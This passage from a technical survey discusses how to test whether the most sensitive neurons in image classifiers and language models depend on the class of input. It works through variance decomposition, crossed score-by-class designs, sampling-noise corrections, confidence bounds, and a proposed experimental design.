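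Under the loosest requirement, every digit's list includes every neuron, as either usually on or usually off. The reported ratios are 0.90 to 0.93, but they would all be 1 if the neurons' states were ignored, so the ratio presumably counts only neurons in the same state. If so, each digit differs from its closest match in the usual state of only 7% to 10% of the neurons. However, the ratios compare only which neurons are active, and two active neurons can differ greatly in sensitivity.

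In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen2.5-3B questions from 14 subjects, including mathematics, law and history. For each subject, they listed the 500 neurons in each layer that were most active, on average, at the end of the question. The lists overlapped heavily in the early layers, less in the middle layers, and more again in the late ones, so overlap does not always fall steadily with depth. Unrelated subjects shared many neurons, and related subjects shared more.

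These lists rank neurons by activation, so they are only indirect evidence about sensitivity. The overlap may return because all the questions are multiple choice, so near the output the model has to produce the same kind of answer whatever the subject. An image classifier has to produce a different result for each class. The lists may therefore differ most in the layers where the network's task differs most between classes, which aren't necessarily the deepest.

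### Sobol indices and depth

A list of top neurons doesn't record how large the differences between neurons are. Kharyuk and colleagues worked with variances instead, and included the class of the image as a factor alongside the changes they made to it. Their main measure is the first-order Sobol index of a factor:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

Here f is the neuron's output, xᵢ is the factor, and E[f | xᵢ] is the neuron's average output when that factor is fixed and all the others vary. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of f. The calculation requires the factors to be independent.

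As an example, suppose a neuron has these outputs on two classes, in colour and in greyscale:

| | Colour | Greyscale | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Truck | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The four outputs have a variance of 5. The class averages, 5 and 1, have a variance of 4, so the index for class is 4/5, or 0.8. The averages for colour and greyscale have a variance of 1, so the index for colour is 0.2. The two indices add up to 1 because removing the colour lowers the output by 2 for both classes.

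If the two truck values are swapped, removing the colour lowers the output for cats but raises it for trucks. The index for class is still 0.8, but the index for colour falls to 0, because the neuron's average output is now 3 with or without colour. The remaining 0.2 comes from the interaction between class and colour. The total Sobol index, a second measure that includes a factor's interactions, would be 0.2 for colour and 1 for class.

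Kharyuk and colleagues calculated these indices for AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 on ImageNet, using about 590,000 to 2.9 million altered images per calculation. In all three networks, the share of variance explained by class alone generally rose with depth, while the contribution of the changes to the image fell, although some deep neurons remained sensitive to simple changes. The order in which the changes were applied had a low first-order index but a high total index, so it mattered mainly in combination with other factors.

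The size of the class index depends on how strongly the images are altered. For the Sobol calculations, Kharyuk and colleagues applied a set of five or seven changes to each image, and class would have accounted for a larger share of the variance if the changes had been milder. This matters less for the trend with depth, because all the layers received the same images.

A more serious limitation is that these indices divide up the variance of a neuron's output, not of its sensitivity. A high class index means the neuron's average output differs between classes, which is a form of selectivity. A classifier has to separate the classes by its last layer, so this index should rise with depth even if the same neurons were the most sensitive for every class. The analysis also doesn't include the individual photograph as a factor, so it doesn't measure how much photographs of the same class differ.

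### Splitting sensitivity into three parts

The same kind of calculation works for sensitivity if one measures it separately on each image. Each value is then the sum of three parts:

sensitivity = common part + class part + image part

The common part is the neuron's average over all the classes. The class part is the difference between its average for one class and that overall average. The image part is whatever remains for the individual image. Suppose three neurons have these sensitivities on four photographs:

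| Neuron | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Truck 1 | Truck 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A averages 6 overall, 7 on cats, and 5 on trucks. Its value of 8 on the first cat is therefore 6 + 1 + 1, and its value of 4 on the second truck is 6 − 1 − 1.

The average over the three neurons is 4 on every photograph. In real data this average would vary from image to image, and one should first subtract it from each image's values, because raising every neuron's sensitivity by the same amount doesn't change their order. The variance of the common part is the average squared distance of 6, 5 and 1 from 4, which is 14/3, or 4.67. The other two variances are the average squares of the class parts and the image parts.

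| Part | Variance, all three neurons | Variance, A and B only |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all images | 4.67 (78%) | 0.25 (11%) |
| Specific to the class | 0.67 (11%) | 1 (44%) |
| Specific to the image | 0.67 (11%) | 1 (44%) |

If the sensitive neurons are a property of the network, the common part should be by far the largest. A large class part would support listing the sensitive neurons separately for each class, but if the image part is also large, even those lists would describe single images poorly. When the four photographs are only a sample, some of the variation between images remains in the class averages and makes the class part look larger than it is.

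With all three neurons included, 78% of the variance is common to all images, although A ranks first for cats and B for trucks. Most of this common share comes from C, which always ranks last, and without C it falls to 11%. The variance should therefore be split for the whole layer and again for only the most sensitive neurons, with one set of photographs used to choose those neurons and another to calculate the variances.

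## Whether the class of the image or the choice of class score makes the difference

Studies of how neurons affect the output usually measure their effect on the "cat" score for cat photographs and on the "truck" score for truck photographs, so the images and the score change together. If neuron P ranks above neuron Q for cats but below it for trucks, either change could be the reason. Measuring the neurons' effect on the "cat" score for the truck photographs would show whether changing the photographs alone is enough to put Q above P.

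If the choice of class score makes the difference, the network may be using its neurons in much the same way on every photograph. The lists of most sensitive neurons for cats and trucks would then differ only because the researcher measured sensitivity for a different output each time.

### In the last layer, only the score matters

The clearest case is the layer just before the class scores. Each score is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs:

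s_c = Σᵢ W_ic zᵢ + b_c

Here zᵢ is the output of neuron i, W_ic is its weight into the score of class c, and b_c is a constant. The gradient with respect to neuron i is therefore

∂s_c/∂zᵢ = W_ic

The gradients of the "cat" score are the "cat" weights, whether the photograph shows a cat, a truck or nothing recognisable. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) gives the same result for any class score when the classifier is linear in the pixels.

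If a researcher ran the usual comparison in this layer, any two cat photographs would give identical rankings, with a correlation of 1. The correlation between a cat photograph and a truck photograph would be the correlation between the "cat" weights and the "truck" weights, which could easily be near zero. This would look like strong evidence that the sensitive neurons depend on the class of the image, even though the photographs had no influence on the result.

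One layer further back, the image does have some influence. The gradients there are

Uᵀ D(x) w_c

where w_c is the list of weights into the score of class c, and U contains the weights between the two layers (Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped). As before, D(x) records which neurons are on, here those in the last layer. The choice of score affects only w_c, and the image affects only D(x). If two photographs turn on the same last-layer neurons, they give the same gradients for any given score, whatever classes they belong to.

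### Runner-up classes and disagreement within a class

Suri and Evans's Δ, the smallest change to a neuron that alters the prediction, depends on two class scores instead of one. Their formula for the last layer implies that an image can change the ranking of that layer's neurons by Δ only by changing which two classes are compared.

Suppose the network correctly assigns two images to class A, and the other classes are B and C. Each weight difference in the table is a neuron's weight into the competing class's score minus its weight into the score for A. Each push is the margin between the two scores divided by the weight difference.

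| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference towards B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weight difference towards C | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Image 1:** push needed to reach B (margin 1) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Push needed to reach C (margin 6) | impossible | 2 | 6 |
| Smallest push | **0.5** | **2** | **1** |
| **Image 2:** push needed to reach B (margin 6) | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Push needed to reach C (margin 1) | impossible | 0.33 | 1 |
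| Smallest push | **3** | **0.33** | **1** |

The neurons rank 1, 3, 2 from most to least sensitive on the first image and 2, 3, 1 on the second. The order reverses because one image is close to B and the other is close to C, even though both belong to the same class and pass through the same weights. Neuron 3 has the highest average sensitivity over the two images, although it ranks second on both.

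Images of different classes can also produce exactly the same ranking of neurons. For a cat whose runner-up is "dog" and a dog whose runner-up is "cat", the formula compares the same two lists of weights. The pushes have opposite signs, but their order by size is the same. If the competing class is always the runner-up, a network with ten classes has at most 45 different rankings in its last layer, one for each pair of classes. Suri and Evans don't specify which competing class their formula uses. Their general definition implies that it is the class that takes the smallest push to reach, which can differ from neuron to neuron on the same image.

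Some of the variation between images of one class may therefore come from their runner-up classes. A researcher can check this by grouping cat photographs by runner-up, such as "dog", and comparing the neuron rankings within each group. If the rankings agree much better within these groups than across the whole class, the runner-up explains much of the disagreement.

### Ranking neurons for a class without any images of it

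Selvaraju and colleagues report that the gradients of a class score were only weakly correlated with image features, which bears directly on their own comparison of classes. To add a new species to a trained network, they adjusted the weights into its class score until the gradients in an earlier layer matched those predicted from its description. Calculating those gradients requires input images, and they had no photographs of the new species. They report that they could calculate the gradients for a new class whatever the input image showed, and they used random ImageNet photographs.

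If a class's gradients hardly depend on the image, then most of the drop in rank correlation, from 0.817 within species to 0.076 across species, must come from switching the class score rather than the animal in the photograph. There would also be less need for the paper's suggestion that images of the same class agree because they share on and off states, since photographs of unrelated things would agree nearly as well for the same class score.

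They give no figure for how weak the correlation with image features was, but a related experiment shows that the images matter somewhat. They used a network that classified 200 bird species and fitted the weights for new species with three kinds of input.

| Input images | Accuracy on new species | Accuracy on known species |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.9% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 31.5% | 44.9% |
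| Photographs of known bird species | 36.4% | 40.0% |

Guessing among 200 species would be right 0.5% of the time, so even gradients calculated on noise produced a working classifier. That would be hard to explain if each class's gradients depended mainly on having the right images. Still, accuracy on the new species was 12.5 points higher with bird photographs than with noise. These figures measure the finished classifier's accuracy, so they can't be converted into rank correlations.

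Selvaraju and colleagues don't report how neurons rank for the "zebra" score on dolphin photographs. If that ranking had a correlation of 0.7 with the "zebra" ranking on zebra photographs, the choice of score would explain most of the drop to 0.076. If the correlation were 0.1, changing the photographs alone would produce nearly the whole drop. The remark about unrelated images makes the first outcome more likely.

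### Measuring every score on every class of image

A crossed design separates the effect of the image's class from the effect of the chosen class score by measuring every score on images of every class. With ten classes, this gives 100 rankings of neurons, while studies usually measure only the ten where the score matches the images. Gradients need one backward calculation per score, so the crossed design needs about ten times as many. Ablation needs no extra runs, because running an image through the network with a neuron removed gives all the class scores at once.

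Suppose two last-layer neurons have these average outputs and weights:

| | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average output on cat photographs | 4 | 2 |
| Average output on truck photographs | 2 | 4 |
| Weight into the "cat" score | 3 | 1 |
| Weight into the "truck" score | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the outputs by the weights gives the average effect of removing each neuron:

| Photographs | Score | Effect of removing P | Effect of removing Q | P's effect divided by Q's |
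|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | "Cat" | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Cats | "Truck" | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Trucks | "Cat" | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Trucks | "Truck" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 |

A study that measured only the first and last rows would find that P's effect relative to Q's was 36 times as large for cats as for trucks. The crossed design splits this into a factor of 9 from the score and a factor of 4 from the photographs. In this example, the score alone also determines which neuron ranks first. In earlier layers, the two factors may not multiply to give the total, because the "cat" score may depend on certain neurons only when the image contains a cat. The full grid would also show this kind of interaction.

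Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, used nearly this design. They calculated the gradient of every class score on images of all classes and compared the gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles. The gradients of a given score were similar across images of all classes, and slightly more similar when both images belonged to that score's class. The gradients of different scores were nearly at right angles. This held for fully connected and convolutional networks, on several datasets, before and after training.

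Fort and Ganguli's simple mathematical model of these gradients sets the average similarity for the same score to 0.67, to match what they had observed. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of the image pairs in such an average come from two different classes. The gradients were therefore similar even across image classes, as long as the score was the same, and had almost no similarity when the score changed. Selvaraju and colleagues' two correlations have the same pattern of high and near-zero agreement, and in Fort and Ganguli's gradients the choice of score accounts for nearly all of that pattern.

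However, Fort and Ganguli took gradients with respect to the network's weights, not its neurons. The gradient for a weight is the output of the neuron it comes from multiplied by the gradient at the neuron it leads to. The comparisons for the same score and for different scores use the same pairs of images, so most of the contrast between them must come from the gradients at the neurons, not the neurons' outputs. But the last set of weights exaggerates the contrast. The "cat" score doesn't use the weights into the "truck" score, so the gradients of different scores are by definition at right angles there. The contrast at neurons in earlier layers could be smaller.

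Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, studied gradients at the neurons of eight-layer fully connected networks. For each image, Papyan calculated the gradient of the loss under every possible label, as if a cat photograph were labelled "dog", then "truck", and so on, which gives a grid of image classes and labels. In the deeper layers, the averages for the classes stood out clearly from the variation between images, but they stood out less towards the first layers.

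Changing the label does not isolate the class score, though, because the gradient of the loss combines the gradients of all the scores. Each score is weighted by its predicted probability, minus 1 for the score that matches the label. Suppose the network gives a cat photograph a probability of 98% for "cat", 1% for "dog" and 1% for "truck". If the label is "truck", the gradient of the loss is

0.98 g_cat + 0.01 g_dog − 0.99 g_truck

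where each g is the gradient of one class score. The "cat" score has a large weight under every wrong label, so the average for cat photographs still reflects that score as well as the photographs. Taking the gradient of each score separately would avoid this. Papyan's analysis also measures how strong these patterns are across a whole layer, not which neurons rank highest.

For some purposes, it is right to change the images and the score together. To find out which neurons a classifier needs to recognise ski resorts, a researcher should measure how well it recognises ski resorts. Bau and colleagues' ablation lists answer that question, whether the images or the score makes them differ from the lists for other scenes. Researchers need to separate the two influences only if they claim that the images themselves cause the network to rely on different neurons.

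### Perturbations aimed at a class

Response sensitivity avoids part of the problem because its formula doesn't include a class score. If a researcher applies the same kind of random noise or blur to cat and truck photographs, any difference between the lists of most sensitive neurons beyond sampling noise must come from the photographs. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) makes a similar distinction, calling a method of scoring a model's inputs "target-dependent" if its scores change with the chosen output, as gradients do, and noting that methods based only on a model's internal values generally aren't.

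Class scores matter again when perturbations are adversarial, because an attacker uses those scores to decide how to change the pixels. Suppose neuron P computes 3x₁ + x₂ from two pixels and neuron Q computes x₁ + 3x₂. An attack towards "cat" brightens the first pixel by 0.1, which raises P by 0.3 and Q by 0.1. An attack towards "truck" brightens the second pixel by 0.1, which raises P by 0.1 and Q by 0.3. The ranking of the neurons changes even though the original image is the same. Random noise of equal strength in both pixels would make the two neurons equally sensitive.

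Zhang and colleagues' comparison of target classes resembles this example, because they changed the target and kept most of the original images. To measure the influence of the image's class, they would also need to perturb images of dogs and images of trucks separately towards "cat" and compare the two lists. With ten classes, there are 90 combinations of original class and target, because the target for a correctly classified image must differ from the image's own class.

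Using an attack with no chosen target doesn't solve the problem, because such an attack is usually designed to make the correct class less likely. It therefore pushes cat photographs away from "cat" and truck photographs away from "truck". It may also push each photograph towards a nearby class, which then influences the ranking too. A better control is to add the perturbations made for cat photographs to truck photographs, and vice versa. The transferred perturbations may no longer fool the network, but measuring response sensitivity requires only that the pixels change.

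## What a small sample of images can and cannot show

If a researcher ranks neurons on ten cat photographs and again on ten truck photographs, the two rankings will differ even if the class makes no difference, because two different sets of ten cat photographs would also produce different rankings. A small sample can also make a neuron seem more consistent than it is. A neuron that ranks first on all ten photographs might still fail to rank first on a quarter of the photographs in the class. The size of both errors depends on the number of images and can be calculated with simple formulas.

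### How sampling noise imitates class dependence

The formula given earlier for the agreement between two averages is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how much more reliable a test becomes when it has more questions. Suppose a neuron's sensitivity on one image is its average for the class plus a deviation specific to that image. Across the neurons of a layer, the averages have variance c and the deviations have variance v. Two images of the class have only the averages in common, so their correlation is

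r = c / (c + v)

Averaging over m images leaves c unchanged and divides v by m. Two separate sets of m images therefore have a correlation of

R = c / (c + v/m) = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If c is 1 and v is 4, two single images correlate at 0.2. For sets of ten images, v/m is 0.4, so R is 1/1.4, or 0.71.

| Correlation between single images | Sets of 10 | Sets of 50 | Sets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
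| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.817 | 0.98 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

If the neurons' sensitivities on two individual images typically correlate at 0.2, their averages over ten cat photographs and over ten truck photographs would correlate at only about 0.71, even if the neurons' true average sensitivities were identical for the two classes. A researcher who expected a correlation near 1 would wrongly conclude that the sensitive neurons depend on the class.

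Small samples distort lists of top neurons even more. If sensitivities follow a bell curve and two rankings of a 512-neuron layer correlate at 0.71, their top tenths share only about 25 of 51 neurons, a Jaccard index of 0.32. That is far above the 5 expected by chance, but it could be mistaken for a large difference between classes. Even with 100 images per set, the lists share only about 41 neurons. They would overlap more if a clear gap separated the most sensitive neurons from the rest.

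The formula is exact for ordinary correlation, which compares the sensitivity values themselves, if the images are drawn independently from the class and vary by similar amounts. It is approximate for rank correlation. Ten frames from one video count as far fewer than ten independent images because their deviations are nearly the same.

The number of images needed therefore depends on r, which a researcher can estimate by averaging the correlation over pairs of images in a pilot sample. To reach an agreement of 0.95 between two sets, each set needs 361 images if r is 0.05, 76 if r is 0.2, and 5 if r is 0.817, as Selvaraju and colleagues found for gradients. When ablation is measured by accuracy, it usually needs more images than gradients do, because removing one neuron leaves most predictions unchanged. The problem is worse for single weights because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge,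 removing one from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise.

### Correcting for the noise

The remedy is to compare the agreement between classes with the agreement between the within-class splits described earlier, using sets of the same size throughout. If the results for cats and trucks agree as closely as those for two sets of cats, there is no evidence that class affects which neurons are most sensitive.

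Dividing by the within-class agreement gives an estimate of what the correlation between the classes would be with unlimited images:

corrected correlation = R_between / √(R_cats × R_trucks)

Suppose neuron sensitivities measured on ten cat images and ten truck images have a correlation of 0.50, while those measured on two sets of ten images from the same class have a correlation of 0.71. Dividing 0.50 by 0.71 corrects for sampling noise and gives a correlation of 0.70 between the classes. The classes do differ, but noise accounts for 0.20 of the 0.50 gap between the measured correlation and 1.

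Agreement within a class and agreement between classes have to be measured on sets of the same size. If a researcher splits 20 photographs per class into tens, the agreement of 0.71 between the halves applies to sets of ten. Two full sets of 20 from the same class would agree at 0.83, so the agreement between all 20 cat photographs and all 20 truck photographs should be divided by 0.83. Dividing by 0.71 would make the classes look more alike than they are.

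The correction becomes unstable when there are too few images. If agreement within a class is 0.25 and agreement between classes happens to be 0.30, the corrected correlation is 1.2, which is above the maximum possible value of 1, and the researcher needs more images.

The correction hardly changes Selvaraju and colleagues' correlation of 0.076 between species. The corrected value is 0.09 if they compared single photographs, and about 0.08 if they compared averages over the roughly 200 photographs per species.

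### Calibration samples in language models

Recent studies of pruning offer a similar comparison. Many pruning methods run a small collection of text, the calibration set, through a language model and use the results to score its neurons and choose which parts to remove. The calibration set has the same role as a sample of images.

In *GPrune-LLM*, Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by importance scores calculated from their activations. A new sample from the same text source gave almost the same ranking, with a median rank correlation of 0.98. Switching between Wikipedia articles and Wall Street Journal news lowered the correlation to 0.62. Correcting for sampling noise raises this only to 0.63, if both sources are equally repeatable, so nearly all of the change comes from the source of the text. Some neurons moved sharply in the ranking, while others barely moved.

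The 0.98 correlation is between averages over many texts, not single texts. If each sample contained 2,048 texts, as in Liu and colleagues' main experiments, a correlation of only 0.02 between single texts would be enough to produce it.

Liu and colleagues also use repeatability to choose between sources. When the ranking of a group of neurons seems unreliable, they rank the neurons on separate subsets of each source and use the scores from the source whose subsets agree more. With half of it removed, LLaMA2-7B averaged 46.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 44.2% when they chose the source at random. Runs of a closely related version with three random seeds varied by up to 1.6 points, so the gain is probably real but not large.

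Most other pruning studies report how well the pruned model performs, not which neurons they removed. They disagree on how many samples are enough. *SlimLLM* (2025) tried 1 to 64 samples, and the average score on reasoning tests varied erratically, from 46.5 with one sample to 45.1 with 16 and 50.1 with 32. *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) reports only modest gains from doubling the sample from 128 text sequences to 256. In *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026), the pruning method SliceGPT improved sharply between 128 and 512 examples and levelled off beyond 1,024. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) tried 40 to 3,200 samples and found that text prediction was best at around 1,500.

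Performance can level off while the list of removed neurons keeps changing, because redundant neurons can replace one another. *GRASPrune* (2026) reports that average accuracy varied only between 59.4% and 62.1% when the calibration text came from three different sources, and infers that the ranking of the model's parts is reasonably stable. That may be true, but similar accuracy doesn't establish it, whereas comparing the lists directly would.

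Averaging over tasks can also hide differences. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) attributes the apparent robustness of pruning to this averaging, because a calibration source may preserve one ability at the expense of another. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025), the choice of calibration source had fairly little effect on tests of semantic similarity and logical reasoning, but it considerably changed results on sentiment and some question answering.

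### When there are no exceptions

A small sample can also make neurons look more stable than they are. Suppose one neuron is the most sensitive in its layer on all ten cat photographs tested. If it fails to rank first on a share p of all cat photographs, the chance of seeing no exception among n randomly chosen ones is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

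| Cases tested, with no exceptions | Exceptions could still make up as much as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A neuron that ranks first on all ten photographs in a sample could still fail to rank first on about one photograph in four, at the 95% upper confidence bound. For larger samples of n images, the bound is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many images. The bound holds only if the images are sampled randomly from the population of interest, so a hundred photographs of cats on sofas provide little evidence about cats outdoors.

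The bound applies to a claim about one neuron. If a researcher searches a whole layer for neurons that are in the top tenth on every image, some will qualify by chance. Imagine that the top tenth of a 512-neuron layer, 51 neurons, always comes from the same group of 73, and that each of the 73 is in it on 70% of images. Each then has about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of being in the top tenth on all ten images. On average, two of the 73 would be, although they are no more stable than the other 71. The researcher needs new images to test whether neurons found this way are more stable than the rest.

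### Why the top neurons look less extreme on new images

A neuron can enter the top tenth because it is usually sensitive or because it happened to be sensitive to the images sampled. The part due to chance doesn't carry over to new images, so neurons chosen for their high sensitivity on one set will, on average, be less extreme on the next, an effect of selection bias.

How far the most sensitive neurons fall back toward the layer's mean on new images depends on the agreement between the sets. If the sensitivities follow a bell curve, the top tenth of neurons average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the images used to choose them. With an agreement of 0.71 between sets, they will average only about 1.25 standard deviations above it on new images of the same class. If the agreement were zero, they would fall back to the mean.

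This can create an apparent difference between classes. Suppose a researcher chooses the most sensitive neurons on ten cat photographs, then compares their sensitivity on those photographs and on ten truck photographs. Even if the class has no effect, the neurons will seem half a standard deviation more sensitive on cats. A fair comparison would use the truck photographs and a new set of cat photographs, giving about 1.25 for both. Bau and colleagues took this precaution with their ablation rankings.

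### Sampling until the top neurons separate

A researcher can keep taking measurements until the top neurons are clearly ahead of the others, rather than fixing the number in advance. Ghorbani and Zou did this in their removal experiments, keeping a running estimate of each neuron's value and a confidence interval around it. In each round, they measured only the neurons whose interval contained the k-th highest estimate, since only those could still plausibly move in or out of the top k. They stopped when no such neurons remained, apart from a small tolerance. The intervals were based on each neuron's observed variance, so neurons with steady effects dropped out of the sampling sooner.

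In a network with 2,976 channels that classified faces by gender, most channels needed fewer than 10,000 measurements, compared with about 100,000 when all channels were treated the same. The values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of sampling for networks that learn one task after another.

The bounds account only for what varies between measurements. In Ghorbani and Zou's method, this is the random order in which neurons are removed, and also the images if each measurement uses a new batch. If the images stay the same, more measurements make the estimate more precise for those images but give no information about others. Their results on single classes use few images. They split the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in half, which leaves about 25 per class in each half, and they used 25 carousel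 images to compare two methods. With 25 test images, the 8% accuracy that remained after they removed 20 neurons would mean two correct answers, and its 95% interval would run from about 1% to 26%.

A researcher can cover variation between images by drawing a new image from the class for every measurement. The bounds then apply to the class, and the neurons near the cut-off automatically get the most images.

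### A stability test with nested samples

One published test seems to show that a list of the most influential neurons hardly depends on the sample of images. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) identified the 16 neurons in one layer that most influence a chosen neuron in a later layer. They varied a setting called k from 30 to 190 in GoogLeNet and ResNet50 and compared each list with the one for k = 50. On average, 14.0 to 15.6 of the 16 neurons stayed the same.

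Cao and colleagues cut the images that the network assigns to a class into overlapping patches of three sizes, about 2,500 in total. They sort the patches by how strongly each one activates the target neuron and keep the top k, so k is not a number of randomly sampled images. Then they add up each earlier neuron's influence on the target over these k patches. Increasing k from 50 to 60 keeps the first 50 patches and adds ten more.

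When one sample contains another, their results agree partly because they share patches. Even if every patch gave an unrelated ranking, the total over 50 patches would have a correlation of about √(50/60), or 0.91, with the total over 60 patches that include those 50. The high overlap for values of k close to 50 is therefore weak evidence of stability.

The result for k = 190 is stronger. If the patches ranked neurons in unrelated ways, the correlation would be about √(50/190), or 0.51. Two lists of 16 from a layer of 512 would then share only about three neurons, assuming the scores followed a bell curve. The averages were 14.0 for ResNet50 and 14.9 for GoogLeNet, so the patches must largely agree on which neurons matter. In ResNet50, however, the overlap fell from 15.6 at k = 60 to 14.0 at k = 170, so the choice of k has some effect.

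All the patches come from the same pool of images, and the method selects them because they activate the same target neuron, so they are probably more alike than random patches. The figures are also averages over 50 target neurons, so the lists for some neurons may have changed more than the average. Building a list from each of two separate sets of images would test whether the lists stay the same for new images.

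*Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026), a study of a different kind of pruning, shows how much it can matter when a larger sample includes the smaller one it is compared with. The results of ten random trials had a 91.0% overlap with those of a larger group that included them, and an 89.1% overlap with those of 40 separate trials. The difference is small in this case, but it comes entirely from reusing the same trials.

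### New images, new classes, new datasets and new networks

A claim that the most sensitive neurons stay the same can extend to new photographs of the same class, other classes, other datasets or other networks. Each extension needs its own repeated tests, and more tests of one kind can't make up for too few of another.

| The result should hold for | What the study has to sample |
|---|---|
| New cat photographs | Many cat photographs |
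| Other classes | Many classes |
| Photographs from other sources | Several datasets |
| Networks trained again | Several trained networks |

With a thousand photographs each of cats and trucks, a researcher can compare those two classes very precisely, but the sample size for a claim about classes in general is still two. A neuron that ranks first for both could fail to rank first for as many as 78% of the other classes.

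Hayne and colleagues tested 50 classes in AlexNet but only eight in each of their other three networks. A pattern that holds in all of eight randomly chosen classes could still fail in up to 31% of the rest. Ghorbani and Zou conclude that every class has a small number of critical neurons, but they show results for only four classes. Other research makes their conclusion plausible, but results from four classes alone could not rule out exceptions in about half of all classes.

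Treating each pair of classes as independent evidence exaggerates how much evidence there is. Ten classes form 45 pairs, but each class appears in nine of them, so one unusual class changes nine values. Suppose nine classes agree with each other at 0.8 and the tenth agrees with each of them at 0.2. The average over the 45 pairs is 0.68. Assuming the pairs are independent would understate the uncertainty, giving a standard error (a measure of how far such an average typically is from the true value) of about 0.04.

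Leaving out one class at a time gives a more honest figure. Without the unusual class the average is 0.80, and without any of the others it is 0.67. The standard error is then

√( ((n − 1)/n) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā)² )

where n is the number of classes, Aᵢ is the average without class i, and Ā is the mean of the Aᵢ. The result is 0.12, about three times as large. Pruning studies face the same issue. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026), for example, averages 21 overlaps between lists of removed layers, but the 21 values come from only seven lists.

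Changing the dataset may alter the ranking even if the class names stay the same. Cats in studio portraits can differ from cats in phone snapshots the way two classes do. Liu and colleagues' drop from 0.98 to 0.62, though it concerns text, suggests that two samples from one source can agree almost perfectly and still give a poor estimate of the ranking on another source.

If the network is trained again, a given neuron may have no counterpart in the new network. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes, so neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another trained from different starting weights. In *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), five networks that detect attacks on connected devices differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. After pruning, they shared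 only about 12% of their remaining weights.

Shared starting weights preserve some overlap between networks trained on different images. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) pruned image classifiers that started with the same weights but trained on increasingly different sets of images. The overlap between the pruned networks dropped sharply once the training images differed, but stayed well above the 0.026 expected by chance.

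The degree of stability can carry over to a network trained from new starting weights. A researcher can test whether the lists of most sensitive neurons for cats and trucks agree at about 0.7 in each of five networks, even though the lists contain different neurons each time.

### A minimal design

To test whether the most sensitive neurons depend on the class, a study could start with 20 randomly chosen classes and 150 images of each from outside the training data. It would randomly split each class's images into three sets of 50.

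| Images of each class | Use |
|---|---|
| Set 1 (50 images) | Choose the most sensitive tenth of neurons in each layer |
| Set 2 (50 images) | Measure sensitivity for the comparisons |
| Set 3 (50 images) | Repeat the measurement on separate images |

If single images correlate at 0.2, sets of 50 images give a within-class agreement of 0.93. If a pilot sample gives a much lower correlation, the sets should be larger. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so each of the three sets would have about 16, and the agreement would drop to 0.80. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class but only ten classes. Testing all ten covers every class in that network, but it doesn't support claims about networks trained on other classes.

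The perturbation must be the same for every class. If the study measures the effect on the output, it should calculate every class score on images of every class. For each layer, the researcher then compares set 2 of each class with set 3 of the same class, which gives 20 within-class values, and with set 3 of every other class. Each comparison uses 50 images from each set. The noise correction applies to correlations but not to the Jaccard index, so for lists of top neurons it is best to report the within-class and between-class overlaps side by side.

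To prevent selection bias, the researcher chooses the top neurons for cats using the cats in set 1, then compares those neurons' sensitivity on the cats and the trucks in set 2. The selection favors neither group because it uses no photographs from set 2.

The main result, the difference between within-class and between-class agreement, needs an interval. Leaving out one class at a time gives a standard error that accounts for the overlap between pairs, and about two standard errors on either side of the difference give a rough 95% interval. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes an interval that covers variation in both calibration samples and test articles. It compares pruned models using five calibration samples and 200 test articles. Each round redraws five samples and 200 articles at random with replacement, then averages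 the 1,000 resulting differences. The middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. According to the paper, averaging over the five samples first can understate how much the choice of sample matters. Anyone who adapts this method to images should split them into sets before redrawing, because otherwise the same photograph could end up on both sides of a comparison and inflate the agreement.

Measuring response sensitivity takes 6,000 passes through the network, one for each of the 3,000 images and one for each perturbed copy, so repeating the design on five separately trained networks takes little compute. Ablating every neuron in a layer of 512 takes about 1.5 million passes per network. For ablation, Ghorbani and Zou's sampling can reduce the computation needed to choose the top neurons on set 1, while sets 2 and 3 are kept for the comparison.
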